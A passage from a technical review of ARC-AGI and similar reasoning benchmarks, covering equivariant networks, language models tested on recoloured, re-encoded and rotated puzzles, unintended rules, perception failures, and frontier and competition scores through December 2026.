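Symbol equivariance alone doesn't explain the 0% score. A symbol-equivariant network can't store that a particular symbol means "wall", but it could in principle work out each symbol's role from the maze itself. The start and the goal each occur once, the route marker never occurs in the input, and walls and floor form different patterns. The test mazes never have their walls and floor swapped, so treating the symbols alike doesn't contradict any of the correct answers. Recognising the roles from their patterns may have been too hard to learn from 1,000 examples.

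There could also be a technical reason. The route marker's slots are empty in every cell of the input. If the network also has slots for another symbol that never occurs in these mazes, such as one for padding, it must score the two symbols alike, so it could never score the route marker higher, even if it had found the route. Either way, the experiment shows that this network needs distinct symbols to learn mazes, but not that every symmetric network would fail to solve them.

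Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, took the opposite approach and built the role of walls into the network. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all apply the same small network repeatedly, and each cell receives information only from the 3×3 area around it. In the maze version, walls block this exchange. This version has only 41,000 weights and matched the stored path in 86.6% of the Maze-Hard test mazes.

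The grid can grow without retraining because every cell applies the same rule and needs no coordinates. On a different collection of mazes, a version with 10,000 weights solved every test maze of 201×201 cells, far larger than the mazes it had trained on. This network had less to learn than TRM did, because it was built so that information travels between neighbours but not through walls, which is most of what breadth-first search requires.

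### ARC with eight variants per task

On ARC-AGI-1, SE-RRM scored 45.3% (95% confidence interval 40.4% to 50.2%) and TRM scored 44.6% (39.7% to 49.4%). The intervals overlap almost completely, and the difference is about three of the 400 tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, SE-RRM scored 7.1% and TRM scored 7.8%, a difference of less than one task out of 120. The built-in symmetry therefore gave no clear improvement over TRM on either benchmark.

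The symmetry did allow much less augmentation. SE-RRM trained on only the eight rotations and reflections of each task, with no recoloured copies, while TRM used 1,000 variants. This is useful, but TRM may need far fewer than 1,000, since ARC Prize found that HRM came within 4% of its best score with 30. Training TRM on the same eight variants as SE-RRM would better show how much the symmetry reduces the need for augmentation.

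Freinschlag and colleagues also turned TRM into SE-RRM step by step. TRM started at 44.6%, the earlier steps lowered its score to 32.3%, and the last step, adding the equivariant design, raised it to 45.3%. Random stopping alone lowered the score to 34.8%. Jolicoeur-Martineau had seen something similar after removing TRM's early stopping rule, and suspected that the network then spent too much time on the same examples. Matching the remaining settings also made TRM smaller. The 13-point rise therefore shows that the equivariant design works much better than TRM's under SE-RRM's settings, but not that adding symmetry to TRM under its own settings would raise its score at all.

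### Fixed connections between cells

The experiments with TRM's two versions concern positions rather than symbols. The fixed-position layer replaces attention with a learned matrix that has an entry for every pair of cells.

This arrangement suits Sudoku because the same 20 cells constrain a given cell in every puzzle. The network can store these connections once, which probably explains its 13-point lead over the version with attention. In a maze, the connections between cells depend on where the walls are. A matrix for 900 cells also has 810,000 entries, compared with 6,561 for a Sudoku. What the network learns about a corridor in one corner does not carry over to the opposite corner. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this version's failure on mazes and its lower ARC scores to a poor match between the design and the tasks, and to too many weights on large grids.

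Fixed connections can work on larger grids if they are the same everywhere. Etcheverry and colleagues first used ordinary attention between cells on Sudoku and ARC. The learned attention weights depended almost entirely on where a neighbour was, rather than on what the cells contained. Results improved when they made the weights depend only on relative position. Their ARC network, with 3.5 million weights, scored 48.8% on ARC-AGI-1. It has far fewer position weights to learn than TRM's fixed layer because each cell takes input from only nine positions and all cells share the same rule.

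The Sudoku network had more trouble, which is expected given that cells in the same row can be eight steps apart. It solved 75.6% of Sudoku-Extreme in a single run of 2,048 updates. Its updates are partly random, so repeated runs can give different answers. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence from 512 runs raised the score to 92.7%.

### Giving the network rows and columns

ARC grids vary in size, unlike those in Sudoku and Maze-Hard, so if a network numbers cells in reading order, the same number can refer to different positions. The 11th cell begins the second row of a grid ten cells wide but is still in the first row of a grid 12 cells wide.

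In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how much the encoding of position matters. They trained a separate vision transformer for each of the 400 public training tasks. A vision transformer is a transformer that processes an image as a set of small patches, here single cells. Each network trained on a million examples produced by a program that generates new examples of the tasks. With cells numbered in reading order, the networks solved only 18% of the test grids. Many of the wrong answers had the wrong size, including one with 19 cells instead of 20.

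Li and colleagues then padded every grid to a fixed height and width before flattening it, added tokens to mark the ends of rows and the edges of the grid, and encoded row and column separately. The share of solved test grids rose to 66%. They consider the two-dimensional padding a main reason, because with it each place in the sequence always corresponds to the same row and column. In a smaller experiment on 100 tasks, removing the border tokens lowered the score by 4.6 points.

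About a tenth of the tasks still had success rates below 5%. In one of them, which requires finding the largest rectangular patch in a grid, the network's attention mostly followed colour. It failed to distinguish a green cell inside the patch from one just outside. Li and colleagues thought that the position vectors had too little influence. In language, a word's meaning usually matters more than its exact position, but in these grids a cell's position can matter as much as its colour.

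They therefore made three additions. The network could learn how strongly to weight position against colour, attention took account of the distance between two cells, and ordinary image-processing software gave each cell a number for the object it belonged to. With all three, the networks solved 75% of the test grids and reached at least 95% on more than half of the tasks. Distance mattered most, and without it the other two additions made the network perform worse than before.

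A million examples per task did not make up for the missing row and column information, at least in these small networks. This is good evidence that position information matters for applying ARC rules. Some of the improvement, however, comes from getting the grid size right, a rather basic part of the task. The experiment also provides little evidence about finding a rule from three examples, because each network was trained on a million examples of a single rule. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) object in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* that these networks cannot solve any unseen task, a limit that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

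Hu and colleagues kept closer to the original test. Their network, VARC, has 18 million weights and no repeated block. It first trains on the 400 training tasks, then on the demonstrations of each new task separately, which takes about 70 seconds. Like HRM and TRM, it has a learned label for every task. They place each grid on a canvas of 64 by 64 cells, at a random position and enlarged by a random whole number, and cut the canvas into patches of 2 by 2. VARC scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Adding up the design changes one at a time gives this progression on ARC-AGI-1:

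| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| One-dimensional positions, no canvas | 26.8% |
| Two-dimensional relative positions | 43.0% |
| Patches of 2 by 2 cells | 45.4% |
| Random placement on the canvas | 48.3% |
| Random enlargement | 54.5% |

The change in positions appears to add 16 points. But when Hu and colleagues replaced the finished network's two-dimensional relative positions with one-dimensional ones, it lost only 3.5 points. The two changes differ slightly because the first version also lacked relative positions. Another likely reason for the smaller loss is that the 2 by 2 patches already group vertically adjacent cells, so the finished network has other information about which cells are neighbours.

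When Freinschlag and colleagues gave TRM two-dimensional positions, its score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 44.6% to 38.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, and Jolicoeur-Martineau had chosen TRM's other settings for one-dimensional positions. The same change raised TRM's score on Sudoku from 71.9% to 76.5% and made no difference on mazes. Two-dimensional positions are important for a network that has no other way to determine which row a cell is in. The benefit is small for a network that has learned the layout some other way or whose grids always have the same width, and it may depend on the settings.

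VARC and TRM trained on different data, although Hu and colleagues present VARC's ten-point lead as a controlled comparison because both networks train from scratch on ARC data. VARC also trained on 1,000 additional examples of each training task, generated by a program that a person had written for those tasks, and TRM did not. A combination of several VARC networks reached 60.4%. Etcheverry and colleagues list 65.8% for LoopViT, a later vision network that repeats its layers and alternates attention over the whole grid with attention over nearby cells.

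### Symmetry built in or learned from copies

CompressARC, the network by Liao and Gu, has more symmetry built in than any of these. Besides favouring no colour or orientation, it treats the demonstrations alike whatever their order. The network takes random numbers *z* as its input and turns them into all the grids of a task, including the missing answer. For each task, training adjusts the weights and the distribution of *z* to minimise

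KL(*N*(*μ*, *Σ*) ‖ *N*(0, *I*)) + cross-entropy

*N*(0, *I*) is a standard normal distribution, which favours no colour or direction, and *N*(*μ*, *Σ*) is the learned distribution of *z*. The first term measures how much information *z* contains beyond chance. The second measures the information needed to correct the network's predictions of the known grids. Both can be counted in bits, and their sum approximates the length of a compressed description of the task. The idea is that the shortest description of the known grids will usually also fill in the missing one correctly.

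A departure from symmetry has to save more bits than it adds. The table that CompressARC stored for "Color the Boxes" takes about 4.6 bits. Without it, specifying which of the four colours a cell has would take two bits per cell, so the table saves bits overall once it covers three cells.

SE-RRM has no such accounting for its task labels, but its training constantly pulls them towards zero, three times as strongly as TRM's does. A label of zeros treats all colours alike, so differences between colours should remain only if they help to predict the grids.

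CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks, at about 20 minutes per task. For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on only the demonstrations of each task, and it scored 0.75%. U-Nets can do much better on ARC, since one that Hu and colleagues trained with VARC's method reached 47.5%. Built-in structure seems to matter most when a network has only a few examples to learn from. This structure is also a kind of prior knowledge, because Liao and Gu used the training tasks to decide which operations to give CompressARC.

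Hu and colleagues came close to testing whether the symmetry has to be built in. They skipped VARC's general training and let the network learn each task only from its demonstrations and recoloured, rotated and reflected copies of them. It scored 26.4%, above CompressARC's 20%, even though VARC's design does not treat colours or directions alike. VARC also has over 200 times as many weights and takes a vote over 510 views of each test input, so the two methods differ in more than their source of symmetry. Still, the result shows that a network can do at least as well by learning the symmetry from copies, even when it has only one task to learn from.

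## Language models on recoloured and re-encoded puzzles

Unlike HRM or TRM, a language model has been trained on a lot of text about digits and colours before it gets a puzzle. It usually receives an ARC grid as rows of digits, and its training data may include ARC tasks in the same form. Researchers test how much a model depends on the familiar digits by replacing each one with the same substitute throughout a task, which leaves the task's logic unchanged. If the model then solves fewer tasks, part of its earlier score came from something other than the logic.

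Exposure to ARC is one possible explanation, but there are others. Digits have an order, which a model might use even though ARC's numbers are only labels. The new symbols may have distracting meanings, as # and & do in program code. Changing the symbols can also change how the text is split into tokens. A token is often several characters long, so "8686" may become two tokens for 86, which makes a rule about single cells much harder to detect.

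Shuffling the ten digits among themselves would avoid most token problems, because the model would still read the same ten symbols, only with new meanings. The best-known tests replace the digits with something else, so they change the tokens as well.

### From random words to punctuation marks

In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) tested several language models on 800 ARC tasks without extra training. The best, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, solved 85 tasks when the grids were written as digits. The researchers then replaced the digits with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so a grid might consist of word fragments and stray characters. The model solved an average of 44 tasks across five random choices of tokens.

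The model had almost certainly never seen ARC tasks in this form, so it must have been able to continue some patterns whatever the symbols. But it also lost about half its score. Contamination, meaning that the test tasks were in the training data, might explain some of the loss, since these ARC tasks had been public since 2019. Unfamiliar symbols also lowered its accuracy on puzzles it can't have memorised. Mirchandani and colleagues generated new sequence puzzles with rules such as reversing, swapping and repeating, and the same model's accuracy fell from 75% with ordinary tokens to 58% with random ones. The relative loss on ARC was about twice as large.

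The researchers also replaced the model's learned token vectors with completely new ones. On very simple puzzles, a model with 8 billion weights did about as well as before if the new vectors were statistically similar to the old ones, and worse if they were more spread out.

More than two years later, the same kind of test still lowered the score of a much stronger model. In an appendix to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced ARC's ten digits with punctuation marks and other symbols, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on the public evaluation tasks, with medium reasoning effort:

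| Benchmark | Run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% |

On ARC-AGI-1, the score fell by about 14 points in both runs, or roughly 55 of the 400 tasks, which is too consistent to be chance. The ARC-AGI-2 figures are less certain because a drop of six to ten points is only about seven to twelve of 120 tasks.

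Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and conclude that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the numerical code. That is plausible, but some of the loss could come from how the grids were formatted. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine ways of writing a grid as text, including comma-separated values, Python lists and ASCII symbols. Comma-separated values worked best, and a poor choice lowered performance by around 10%. GPT-5.2's relative loss on ARC-AGI-1 was about 18%, so format probably doesn't explain all of it. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), which presents a specialised solver, describes removing most of a language model's vocabulary before training it on ARC, partly because tokenisation causes many common errors.

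GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks when the digits were replaced with symbols that hardly anyone uses for these tasks, so most of its success did not depend on the digits.

### The colour code that nobody mentioned

*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) lists ARC's standard colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is pink. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompts mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Yet Chollet and colleagues report that the model's reasoning on one task included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid".

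The model is unlikely to have guessed, since assigning the ten colours at random would give it a 1 in 90 chance of getting both of these right. The colour code of text terminals, another possible source, doesn't match either, because it makes 3 yellow and 6 cyan. The model had evidently learned the code from material about ARC and recognised the format from the grids alone.

This is good evidence of exposure to ARC, but not of memorised answers. The code is the same for every task, so it gives no information about a new task's rule. A model could also have learned it from the public training tasks, which are meant for training, or from articles and display software. Memorisation is still possible, because the hidden tasks used to test commercial models have passed through the companies' systems and could have leaked. A direct test would be to leave out the demonstrations. If a model still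 produced the right grid for a task with an arbitrary rule, it would almost certainly have memorised the answer.

Chollet and colleagues also describe a broader problem, which they call knowledge-dependent overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, so a hidden test set exposes the problem. Reasoning models, however, can adapt to tasks that differ somewhat from their training data, as long as that data covers the general area well. If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, a model trained on a lot of public material can do well on the hidden set without having trained on any of the hidden tasks. Its score is accurate for tasks of that kind but overstates how well it would handle unfamiliar ones. Chollet and colleagues claim that this is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they don't know whether it is deliberate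 or how much it raises scores.

They see the same dependence on knowledge in mathematics and programming, where AI systems are most reliable when their training covers the subject and answers can be checked. They write that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in this way. That seems too strong, since people also reason better about familiar things, but people may depend on knowledge much less than AI systems do.

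The symbol test measures only part of this effect. A model trained on thousands of recoloured tasks might score just as well when the symbols change, but still depend on having been trained on similar rules.

### Turning the grid

Rotating a puzzle keeps its symbols and changes only their positions. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*, gave four language models the same Sudokus in all eight rotations and reflections. These were diffusion models, which begin with a blank answer and can fill in its cells in any order. Each board had some digits filled in, and the researchers scored only blank cells whose digits followed from the visible ones. With 32 such cells per board, the results were:

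| Model | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one orientation | Solved in all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLLaDA-8B | 75.2% | 99.0% | 23.8% |
| Dream-7B | 68.0% | 98.9% | 17.4% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 66.3% | 98.9% | 12.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | 3.9% | 24.9% | 0.0% |

If Dream-7B's success in each orientation had been independent of its success in the others, it would have solved about 4.6% of the boards in all eight orientations. It solved more than that, but the actual figure is much closer to 4.6% than to the 68% that a model unaffected by orientation would reach.

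A model that answers partly at random would also give mixed results on eight attempts at an unrotated board, so Hong and colleagues compared eight attempts at one orientation with one attempt at each of the eight orientations. The gap between the share of boards solved at least once and the share solved every time was 22 to 82 points larger when the orientation changed, so randomness was not the main cause of the mixed results.

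Their work on mathematics problems shows how an average can hide such effects. When they consistently renamed the variables, LLaDA-8B's accuracy rose slightly, from 28.5% to 30.2%. But the model's answers went from right to wrong on 8.1% of all the problems, and from wrong to right on another 9.8%. An unchanged average after recolouring would therefore not prove that a model ignores colour. GPT-5.2's loss of 14 points is also a net figure, so the symbols may have changed the outcome on more tasks than that.

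Part of the difficulty comes from reading a grid row by row. In a 9×9 grid, a quarter turn can change a step to the right (a distance of 1 in the sequence) into a step down (a distance of 9). An attention layer that uses only these distances and has to respect rotation exactly must therefore treat the two alike. A distance of 1 also connects the end of one row to the start of the next, and a quarter turn can change that into a distance of 73. Hong and colleagues prove that following all such links collapses the 161 possible distances into three classes: zero, the other even numbers and the odd numbers. The layer could then distinguish pairs of different cells only by whether the two cells would have the same colour on a chessboard. This does not help with Sudoku, so a model of this type has to learn the symmetry through its layers working together.

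Training can help a lot. After ordinary fine-tuning on Sudoku, LLaDA-8B solved 47.7% of the boards in every orientation. Adding random rotations and reflections barely changed the figure, at 46.0%. Training instead on partly solved boards, like those a solver reaches on the way to the answer, raised it to 74.8%, and combining these boards with the rotations and reflections raised it to 86.1%.

Two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also solved some Sudokus in one orientation but not in another. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

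Results on Go problems are similar. *TsuGO* (2026) tested whether language models gave the same answer after a problem was changed into an equivalent one. On average, 60.0% of answers stayed the same after a 180-degree rotation, 64.4% after a horizontal reflection, and 77.8% after black and white were swapped along with the side to move. Changing positions therefore disrupted the models more than changing colours. Some answers may have changed only because a model can give different answers to the same problem when asked twice.

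### Right grids from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues had tried the symbol test because they kept finding models that used ARC's digits as numbers. Their main study used ConceptARC, a collection of simpler ARC-style tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", with 480 test grids in total. They asked three reasoning models from 2025 for both the output grid and the rule in words. With one attempt per grid and medium reasoning effort, the models got these shares of the grids right:

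| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Image | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73% | – |

When given the tasks as text, o3 did slightly better than people, who saw them as pictures. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and those that were wrong.

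In one task, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorts the shapes by size, breaks ties by colour number, and removes the first two. This fits every demonstration but gives the wrong answer on the test grid. The tie-break also depends on the arbitrary colour code, so a recolouring could change the order of the shapes. In another task, which asks for the colour in the middle, Claude listed the least frequent numbers and picked the second smallest, which happened to give the right grid.

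About 27% of o3's correct text answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. The difference is probably real but may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers could not classify the rules for another 19% of the correct human answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%. People might also use number tricks if they saw numbers instead of colours. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They argue that how models reach high scores on the numerical version matters whatever people would do, because developers present those scores as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

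In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the model's answer followed from the rule it stated, though the model may have found the answer another way. The stated rules varied more between attempts than the scores did. When the models tried 48 of the grids three times, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only slightly more than half the cases. A model that states an unintended rule on one attempt may therefore still be able to find the intended one.

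According to the published percentages, o3 with text and Python gave an intended rule for about 275 grids and got 96% of them right. It gave an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations for about 137 grids and got 55% of those right. A single test grid therefore exposed a little under half of the unintended rules, and more test grids should expose more.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tried this with 1,600 new tasks, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. They also needed new tasks because models may have trained on ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023. The best open-weight model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. Every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks.

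Qwen3.5-27B would have completed about 63% of the tasks if it had applied each task's rule correctly either to every input or to none, and about 1% if its successes had been independent of one another. The models evidently often used a rule that worked on only some inputs, or made mistakes in applying the right one. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Mondorf and colleagues also left out proprietary models, which may be more consistent.

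The models' internal representations grouped tasks mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, even when the rules were otherwise quite different. So the models do form some general categories, but these do not closely match the concepts that ConceptARC's designers had in mind.

Another way to check a rule is to ask for more than the output grid. *PotARCin* (2026) adds five tests for each rule, which it calls definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with two runs each, low-effort versions of newer models did well on the grid but often failed at least one of the five:

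| Model | Output grid correct | All five other tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% |

Some decline is inevitable because passing five tests is harder than passing one. But Claude scores higher than GPT-5.4 on the grids and nine points lower on the other tests, so the usual score is a poor predictor of what else a model can do with a rule.

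### Seeing the grid or finding the rule

With images, Beger and colleagues found that scoring models on their output grids made them look worse at abstraction than they were. Using Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids but drew only 29.2% correctly. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong. Python probably helped because it let them analyse the image with standard software.

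Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that most failures on ARC-style tasks are failures of perception. They had a model describe each image separately, so that it could not find the rule by comparing images at this stage. The solver then received these descriptions along with the images. On Mini-ARC, which has smaller grids than ARC, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8.05% to 20.13%. On ACRE, a test about which objects switch on a light, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 solved 22.0% of problems alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone solved 93.0%.

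The ACRE result is strong evidence that LLaVA-1.5 mainly had trouble seeing the objects. The case for Mini-ARC is weaker, because GPT-4o still failed about 80% of the tasks with the descriptions. The researchers read through its reasoning on 50 tasks and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong:

| Outcome on 50 Mini-ARC tasks | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
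| Perception error | 39 | 24 |
| Reasoning error | 5 | 13 |
| Correct | 6 | 13 |

This method counts a task as a perception failure even if the model would have failed to find the rule anyway. The descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but reasoning errors rose by eight, so about half of the tasks that no longer failed at perception failed at a later step. The first column therefore overstates how much better perception alone would help. The study also used models that were old by late 2025 and did not test ARC-AGI itself.

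Describing each image first may also have helped by giving the model more written material to work through. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models write much less reasoning when a question arrives as an image. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters in response to text and 32 in response to a picture of the same text.

The perception argument must also cover failures on text, where the model receives the exact value of every cell. Many models do better with text than with images, and *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that simply turning ARC grids into images lowered scores. But a model given text still has to work out which cells are above one another. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* reports that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 very simple ARC tasks given as text, and that the sequential layout affected its ability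 to identify objects.

Shortly after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the blogger anokas tested the effect of grid size in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. Language models did much worse on large grids than on small ones, whereas people's success did not depend on grid size. When OpenAI's o1-mini repeated 57 tasks it had solved before, it solved 39 of them again. To make the grids larger while keeping the rule roughly constant, anokas then doubled every row and column of those 39 tasks, and the model solved only eight. It therefore failed about a third of the tasks when they were only repeated and about four fifths when they were enlarged.

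Enlarging a task changes it slightly more than recolouring does, because a rule about single cells becomes a rule about 2×2 blocks and the answer has four times as many cells to get right. But few people would find the larger version much harder. If o1-mini had found the rule in the small grid, it probably failed on the large one because of errors in reading or writing the grid.

The order in which a model reads the grid also matters. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) reports that presenting tasks in several ways could double the accuracy of earlier language models. According to anokas, who worked on the study, one of these ways was reading the grid column by column, which puts vertical neighbours next to each other. Some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts.

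ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor in which the solver must explore small games, has prompted a similar argument. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compared nine ways of presenting the opening screens of two games. The original text encoding scored 3 of 28 points for understanding the scene, and the best alternative scored 25. The sample is small, and understanding a scene better may not lead to winning the game.

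ARC underrates a model's ability to find rules if the model loses track of columns. It may also have exaggerated o3's progress in finding them, as anokas points out, because many tasks have grids of about the size that o3 was the first to handle. This complaint has less force if ARC is meant to measure general ability, since a general system should cope with a large grid. Perception also can't explain why GPT-5.2 solved fewer tasks when the grids were written in punctuation marks, because that change left every cell where it was.

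## Scores of frontier systems up to December 2026

AI systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and about one year to do the same on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-1, the best entry of 2020 solved 20% of the hidden tasks, and in 2023 the strongest language model that Mirchandani and colleagues tried solved 85 of the 800 public ones. Scores rose sharply once companies had trained reasoning models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of a hidden set within the spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the model on many of the public training tasks, which the rules allow.

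The larger run cost about $4,500 per task. A year later, GPT-5.2 cost about $12 per task, largely because it made far fewer attempts in parallel.

### ARC-AGI-2 from 5% to 91%

When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, no system on the leaderboard scored above 5%, according to IntuitionLabs. The main results since then come from three different sets of tasks:

| Date | System | Tasks | Score | Cost per task |
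|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | semi-private | 45% | $77.16 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | semi-private | 54% | $30.57 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, using GPT-5.2 | public | 75% | under $8 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, winner of the 2026 competition | private | 91.25% | about $0.42 at most |

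Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private ones, but has to send them to the companies' servers when it tests commercial models. The private tasks never leave the competition's machines, where entries run without internet access. This makes the private scores the hardest to inflate, but it also excludes the large commercial models, which run only on their owners' computers.

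Poetiq is a company that builds software around other companies' models. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that its system beat Google's Deep Think by nine points for less than half the cost. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq switched to GPT-5.2 at its extra-high reasoning setting a few weeks later and reached 75% on the public tasks. Beger and colleagues had got about 23% from GPT-5.2 on those tasks, with medium effort and no such software. The two results don't show how much of the difference came from Poetiq's software and how much from the extra reasoning.

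ARC Prize (2025) called methods of this kind "refinement loops", in which the system proposes a solution, checks it, and uses the errors to improve it. By the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, The Decoder considered ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 saturated, largely because of such software.

The competition entries caught up later in the year on a far smaller budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private tasks. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed it in the results of 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score.

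With 120 tasks, a score around 90% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a gap of three or four points between two leading teams might be due to chance, but a rise of 67 points in a year is far too large to be. Chen's system also did better than the average participant in the human study, who solved somewhere between 50% and 75% of tasks.

### Agents that write and test programs

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one of the leading systems works. Several copies of a language model act as independent agents, each with its own workspace. Each agent studies the demonstrations, writes a program that turns input grids into output grids, and tests it. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects the solutions and revises the candidate outputs. This system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks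 despite its name.

The invented task with one-row grids shows what testing adds. An agent might write these two programs:

```
def reverse(row):
    return row[::-1]

def exchange(row):
    other = {"red": "blue", "blue": "red"}
    return [other.get(cell, cell) for cell in row]
```

`reverse` and `exchange` both turn red-black-blue into blue-black-red, so both pass the first demonstration. If the second demonstration turns red-red-blue into blue-blue-red, `reverse` fails and `exchange` passes. A model that writes its output grid directly gets no such check, because nobody tells it whether the grid is right.

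An unintended rule can pass this check. Beger and colleagues found Gemini using one that sorted shapes by size and colour number and fitted every demonstration. Two agents may thus write programs that fit all the demonstrations but produce different outputs for the test input. A refiner can compare the programs and judge which rule is more natural, and the second permitted attempt gives some protection against a wrong choice.

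Programs also make position easier to handle. A language model reading a grid as text must track which cell lies below which, and o1-mini solved far fewer tasks when anokas doubled the grid size. In a program, the cell below `grid[r][c]` is `grid[r+1][c]` whatever the grid's width, and the program can copy a thousand cells as reliably as ten. The model still has to find the pattern, but the program applies it to each cell.

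Much of Frieder's work went into fitting a large model onto small hardware. The system runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, on four L4 graphics processors for twelve hours. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 352 gigabytes, but the four processors have only 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some of the model's "experts", sub-networks of which only a few are active for any one token, and stored the rest at three bits per weight. Even with every expert kept, the model would take up about 66 gigabytes at three bits per weight, which leaves room for several agents to work at once.

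Time was also short. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* gives the number of tasks in the competition as 240. If a run covers that many, twelve hours allow three minutes per task. To generate text faster, Frieder's system has a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them together. One of the selected entries also used weights that Frieder had trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Frieder credits the score to many such choices together rather than to any single one.

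### Solvers that never learned language

According to Faisal, a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the same public leaderboard. NVARC, the previous year's winner, scored lower on the private tasks despite using hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has about 2,300 times as many weights as the 76-million-weight model.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a method for training a transformer from scratch on ARC. The network trains at test time on the training tasks and on the demonstrations of the tasks it has to solve. As in HRM and TRM, each task has its own learned vector, which here is added to the tokens. A three-dimensional rotary encoding gives each token's row, its column and which of the pair's two grids it is in. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1,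 about the same as TRM, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

Case and Danger's program, AlexNot, uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, using hand-written detectors for basic patterns. It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (13.33%), running for 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger take this as evidence that symbolic and neural methods work better together. The result does suggest that the two solve partly different tasks, but NVARC's 24.03% was measured on another set of tasks, so comparing the two scores doesn't give the exact gain.

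Much of the gap of about 50 points between the 76-million-weight model and Frieder's system probably comes from what a language model has learned before the competition, especially how to program. It may also have learned about ARC itself, as Gemini 3 Deep Think evidently had when it named colours nobody had mentioned. We can't tell from the scores how much each kind of knowledge contributes, because the two systems differ in so many other ways.

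### Games without instructions

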